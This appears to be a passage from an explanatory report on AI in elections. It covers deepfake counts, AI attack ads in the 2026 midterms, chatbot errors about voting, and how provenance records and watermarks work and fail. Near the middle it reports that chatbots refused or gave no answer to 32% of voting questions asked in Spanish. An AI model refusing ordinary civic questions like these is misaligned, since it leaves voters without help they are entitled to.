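The accord's wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. They would be "seeking to" detect content and "working toward" marking it "as appropriate". The accord was voluntary, set no penalties, and excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Its steps applied only "through 2024". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and pointed out that they included no way to measure progress. Two of the German candidates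 who spoke to Kayser-Bril had similar doubts. Geese said self-regulation had never been very effective, and Carola Rackete wanted binding rules.

The accord also defined deceptive content narrowly, as convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresented candidates or officials, or misinformed people about how to vote. The definition did not cover a chatbot's written answer giving the wrong registration deadline. It also excluded cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, although the companies acknowledged that these could be used for the same purposes.

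A year later the Brennan Center reviewed the companies' performance and concluded, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight. The review's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the reviewers accepted the companies' written claims as true without checking them independently. In June 2026 Verified Voting (2026), a group concerned with election technology, published an open letter asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

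### Seventy-eight deepfakes

Researchers saw no clear sign of the flood that Etzioni feared. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear-cut evidence that AI had affected the US result, but noted that some experts thought the full story was not yet known.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case that the fear was misdirected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They sorted the entries by whether someone meant to deceive, and estimated how much each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

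In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Some were parody and some were chatbot mistakes. The largest group was campaigning, where 19 of 22 uses seemed meant to improve campaign materials. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retribution. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception.

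A photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor could have imitated any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars or less. The New Hampshire call was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily without AI. One video in WIRED's database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Cheap fakes were also far more common. One clip cut the word "not" from a statement by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Another video slowed Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made items. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the ratio in Bangladesh was more than 20 to 1.

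Their explanation is that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for that audience. People who disagree will be hard to persuade however realistic the video is. AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and the extra material competes for the attention of the same partisans.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive about the cases they examined, and it fits what Raterink found about 2020. It is weaker for fakes made in large numbers. A few hundred dollars is a small sum for one fake, but at that price a thousand of them, adapted to different towns and languages, would be expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that somebody still has to get those fakes in front of voters. They were also testing their own pre-election prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, and they judged intent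 and cost themselves.

### What the count could miss

A database of known deepfakes contains only those that somebody identified. The best fakes and those shared in private chats are the least likely to be included. Audio fakes are a particular problem because they offer no visual clues. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that entries may be missing, but points to a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, with 133 entries since September 2023. The similar size of the two lists makes it less likely that WIRED was careless, but both could still be missing the same kinds of fakes.

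Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, also criticized the timing of the verdict, saying that people had been too quick to call AI's impact overblown. In Route Fifty's *How tech impacted "the information environment" of the 2024 election* (2024), he pointed to campaigns that appeared shortly before the US vote, including Russian ones that falsely accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual misconduct and spread a fake video of officials ripping up ballots. The video resembles the fraud scenes in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, although hired actors could stage the same thing.

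Kapoor and Narayanan thought their account of demand might apply best to polarized countries with close races, where each side already reaches its voters. A fake may do more harm where people have fewer ways to check it. In Bangladesh, a conservative, mostly Muslim country, a video falsely showing the opposition lawmaker Rumeen Farhana in a bikini caused outrage. "They trust whatever they see on Facebook," she told Swenson and Chan. The video harmed Farhana whether or not it changed any election result, and it would have harmed her no less if someone had hired a video editor to make it.

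The most serious objection is that counting fakes cannot measure AI's effect on trust. In August 2024 Trump claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit were AI-made. Journalists who had been there and a forensic expert confirmed that the photographs were real (Tech Brew, 2024), so a list of deepfakes would leave out this episode. Kapoor and Narayanan called the tactic of dismissing real images as fake a real danger but set it aside as a separate problem. That is a fair limit for an essay, but it means their count offers little evidence about whether AI made voters less willing to believe true things.

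Precautions may also have kept the numbers down, as Meneses had argued about 2020. PolitiFact noted in its own review of the year that OpenAI had banned the use of its services for political campaigns and blocked images of real people. But by the time Andrew Cuomo used AI video of himself in his 2025 campaign for mayor of New York, AI companies were "quietly abandoning the guardrails" on images and video, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

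### Attack ads in the 2026 midterms

The change was obvious in the next national campaign. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million in spending. By early September it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the total through October 11 was 220 ads and $137 million.

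These are minimum figures, because the group could count only ads that its staff spotted or that were identified in news reports or disclaimers. They also include ads that used AI for scenery or effects without faking a person. Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, and Democrats and their allies sponsored 11%. Sixty-nine percent of the ads had no disclaimer about AI, and the true share was probably higher, since ads with disclaimers are much easier to find.

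Many AI-generated ads showed opponents doing things they had never done. An ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. In Georgia, a Republican group's ad showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. It did not disclose its use of AI, and state law did not require it to. A Michigan ad included a fabricated family photograph of the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed but disclosed its use of AI in both speech and text. Democrats used AI too. Jasmine Crockett enlarged the crowd in one of her Texas primary ads, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

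Some of the ads are hard to classify as true or false. In March the Republican Senate committee released a video of Talarico reading out his old social media posts. He had written the posts, but he never filmed the reading. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. A viewer who noticed the label and knew the scene was artificial could still come away with a stronger impression than the text alone would have left.

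No federal law specifically covered such ads. Solender found that four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertising and 27 more required disclosure. A bill to require disclosure in Texas had failed the year before, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state's primaries were soon full of AI ads. Disclosure rules would not have stopped the Michigan ad, but they suit this kind of advertising better than they suit anonymous fakes, because a campaign can be identified and has a reason to avoid fines.

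The midterms partly support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Most of the $137 million presumably paid for airtime, so distribution was still the expensive part, and a campaign could have hired a lookalike instead of using AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan had described distribution as the obstacle that limits deceptive material, and a well-funded party has already paid to overcome it. The spending figures do not measure whether the ads changed any votes.

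### Wrong answers about voting

Voters could also get wrong or outdated answers about voting from chatbots, as NPR reported in November 2026. The research came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which published its October findings in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). A contractor asked seven AI services common election questions taken from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

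In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures stated outdated or inaccurate facts. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could cause problems such as missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The announcement did not include responses from the companies.

Other tests that autumn gave higher figures, partly because they measured different things. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) described a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. An incomplete answer may be harmless, so the nonprofit's 5.9%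 is a better guide to how often a voter might be misled.

PBS reported that in a 2024 test, four of five chatbots wrongly said voter registration in Nevada closed weeks before election day. The state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. That August, five state officials asked Elon Musk to fix Grok after it gave false information about ballot deadlines.

Kapoor and Narayanan classified chatbot errors as non-deceptive, which is correct as a description of intent. But their argument about distribution doesn't apply to these errors, because someone who asks a chatbot when to register wants the answer and may well act on it, and can believe a wrong date without any partisan feeling. In tests covering Arizona, Nevada and Texas, chatbots also failed to answer more often in Spanish, with 32% of voting questions leading to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the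 same questions in English.

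## Watermarks and provenance records, 2022 to 2026

The companies that signed the 2024 accord promised to work on marking AI-made content so that software could recognize it later. One method is to attach a provenance record, which describes where a file came from and how it has changed. Another is to add a watermark, a signal in the content itself, such as tiny changes to a picture's pixels.

In December 2024, while Wiggers worked there, TechCrunch covered Video Seal, Meta's open tool for watermarking video. The article described "an absolute explosion of fake content online", according to ETCentric's *Meta Rolls Out Watermarking, Behavioral and Concept Models*. TechCrunch's evidence was a fourfold rise in deepfakes in a year, as counted by Sumsub, which sells identity checks and has a commercial interest in the problem.

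In March 2025 TechCrunch asked Google about reports that its experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model could erase visible watermarks from photographs. Google replied that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service. eWeek's *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* added that the model struggled with very large or transparent marks, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not allow users to remove watermarks. The episode was mainly about copyright and offers little evidence on whether the invisible marks in AI-made pictures would survive.

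### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance records, which companies usually call Content Credentials. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) compared them to a nutrition label.

When someone makes a picture with a tool that supports the standard, the tool writes a set of statements about it, for example that an AI model generated it. The tool then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's data that changes completely if a single pixel changes. It puts the hash and the statements into a record and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognized authority links that key to the company that holds it.

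A viewer's software uses the certificate to check the signature, then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The signature check fails if someone has altered the statements, and the hashes differ if someone has altered the picture. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed record and keep the old one, so the file contains its own history.

A valid record proves who signed it and that the signed material has not changed since, but not that the signer told the truth or that the scene happened. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of actors stuffing a ballot box. OpenAI similarly warns users of its image checker that a match does not confirm that a picture is accurate, unedited or in its correct context.

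These records may be more useful for verifying real pictures than for exposing fakes, because a deceiver can delete the record, while a news photographer has every reason to keep it. When Trump claimed that photographs of Harris's Detroit rally were AI-made, signed records from the photographers' cameras would have been further evidence that the pictures were real.

### Invisible marks in pictures and video

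Google DeepMind (2023) introduced SynthID, a watermark for AI-made images, that August and acknowledged it "isn't foolproof". Google has since used it to mark more than 20 billion pieces of content, according to its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

Developers can build this kind of watermark by training two neural networks together. One hides a message in a picture by slightly changing its pixels, and the other tries to read the message back. Before the second network reads the picture, the developers degrade it, for instance by compressing or cropping it, so that the networks learn to hide the message in ways that survive. Training also penalizes visible changes, because a stronger signal is easier to read but more likely to spoil the picture. *Video Seal* (2024) describes a system of this type that learns to withstand video compression, among other changes.

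To check a picture later, software runs the reading network on it and tests whether the result matches the expected message more closely than it would by chance.

### Marks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on this during a year at OpenAI, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). OpenAI built a watermark but did not release it. Willison (2024) quotes a report on the company's internal documents, according to which nearly 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. One reason OpenAI gave publicly for withholding the watermark was that it would disproportionately burden non-native speakers who rely more on AI to write.

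*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) describes the "green list", the simplest watermarking method to follow. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark part of the vocabulary as green, then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green word. The model can still pick a word that isn't green when it is clearly better, but green words appear more often than they otherwise would.

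A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green and *G* of the passage's *T* words are green, the test is:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

A short post gives the detector very little evidence. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word passage would contain about 100 green words by chance. A passage with 125 has a *z* of about 3.5, and if each word had an independent 50% chance of being green, only about one unmarked passage in 4,000 would reach that count. A 40-word passage with the same proportion, 25 green words, has a *z* of only 1.6, and about one unmarked passage in 13 would have at least that many.

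The bonus slightly changes what the model tends to write. Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this by changing only the source of the random numbers used to choose between acceptable words. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can recognize the game afterwards.

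OpenAI's newer method, textGrain, also keeps each word's odds the same on average. Li Xiang, its technical paper's first author, gave a simplified example to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any one key leaves a pattern that the key's owner can look for.

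### How well the text marks work

After "2 + 2 =", a model has only one sensible continuation, so a watermark has nothing to influence. The same problem affects a lot of computer code. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, using 500 general questions and 364 programming problems. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages.

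On ordinary prose, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages that were 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, its AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing.

After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, a complaint spread that marking would make Claude's output worse, especially its code. The same experiment addressed this concern. The watermark made no more difference to prose than running the model again with different random numbers. One model's programs passed their tests 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, while the other model showed no measurable loss on code. These results are reassuring about the method, but outsiders cannot run the same comparison on Claude.

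OpenAI reported better detection for textGrain. At the same 1% target for false alarms, it caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Nemecek and colleagues used different texts and detectors, so the gap between the results does not measure how much better textGrain is.

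Editing makes watermarks much harder to detect. Fan reported that in OpenAI's test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Anthropic says light editing probably will not remove its mark completely, but a full rewrite will. OpenAI's figures suggest that much less than a full rewrite is usually enough, at least for textGrain.

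A 1% false-alarm rate would still be too high for many uses, such as checking students' essays. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more watermarked text. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a paper the French AI company Mistral published in December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Even a correct watermark match does not prove who wrote something. If a student drafts an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A detector could correctly identify Claude's involvement, and a teacher could still wrongly conclude that the student didn't write the essay.

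### Why a missing mark proves little

Signed records and watermarks fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both.

| | Signed C2PA record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of metadata | Destroys the record | Leaves the mark in place |
| Screenshot | Loses the record | Often preserves an image mark |
| Editing | Breaks the match unless the editing tool adds a new record | Weakens the mark, especially in text |
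| False alarms | Unlikely if the key is secure, though the signer can make false statements | Possible, at a rate that depends on the threshold |
| Privacy | May include details about the maker | Need not identify anyone, but can carry an identifier |
| Tools that add no mark | Nothing to check | Nothing to find |

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a watermark protects users' privacy. Anthropic says its watermark cannot be traced to a person, organization or chat, and the published SynthID-Text method contains no user information. But a company could give each customer a different key, then identify which customer generated a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test could distinguish this from a single shared key, so users have to trust the company or wait for an independent audit.

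OpenAI says its tools could still have made an image when a checker finds nothing. Someone may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or the image may predate the marks or come from an unsupported source. Another company's tool could also have made it, since each company generally checks for its own marks. Someone running an open model at home can leave out the marking step. These systems therefore largely do not cover the thousands of downloadable models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

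Brookings, a Washington research institute, concluded in January 2024 that watermarks would mainly help with content from popular models and be of limited use in high-stakes settings. That still seems right. Most people use popular tools and do not try to hide it, so watermarks can identify much ordinary AI content. But someone planning a serious deception before an election has an obvious reason to choose a tool that doesn't add watermarks. If viewers start to assume that unmarked pictures are authentic, widespread watermarking could even make that person's fake more believable.

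### OpenAI's rollout and the European duty

OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024. On May 19, 2026, it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and released a public checker, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It extended SynthID and the checker to supported audio on July 31. On October 5, it announced that text watermarks would follow within weeks for ChatGPT and Codex in the European Union.

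The text watermark was a response to the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the act has required generative AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Providers had until December 2 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

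The companies have applied the rule differently. Anthropic is watermarking text from new Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and users can't turn it off. Outside the EU, OpenAI leaves text unmarked unless a developer turns the watermark on, so a ChatGPT answer that is marked in the EU could be unmarked elsewhere.

The act requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Text watermarks are weakest on interoperability, because companies use separate keys and have no shared place to check a passage against all of them. Access to detectors is also limited. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but most people still could not test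 Claude's text in late November, according to Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026).

This caution has some basis, because a public detector would let someone keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But someone whose writing is wrongly flagged can challenge the result only through the company that produced it. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to disclose their settings and error rates, release matching samples with and without the watermark, and submit to accredited audits. Disclosing error rates would be an easy first step and would not reveal the key.

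### What platforms do with the marks

A mark helps ordinary viewers only if the platform showing the content reads the mark and displays a label. The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator that carried Content Credentials on eight social platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was AI-made.

Larger tests also found many missing labels. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts of AI-made images and videos, or 33%. In a follow-up in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images,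 two years after Meta had promised to label AI-made images there.

Some of these labelling failures can be fixed. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools in the March test, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram labelled some of Meta's own AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked those images with a metadata field that IPTC maintains, and the three platforms apparently did not act on it.

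On December 2, 2026, Instagram made creators more responsible for labeling AI-made images and videos, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Facebook changed its rules the same day to limit the reach of unlabeled AI content, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026). Facebook can enforce that limit only on content it recognizes as AI-made. In March, Instagram, which has the same owner, missed most of the test images even though they came from three companies that mark their output.
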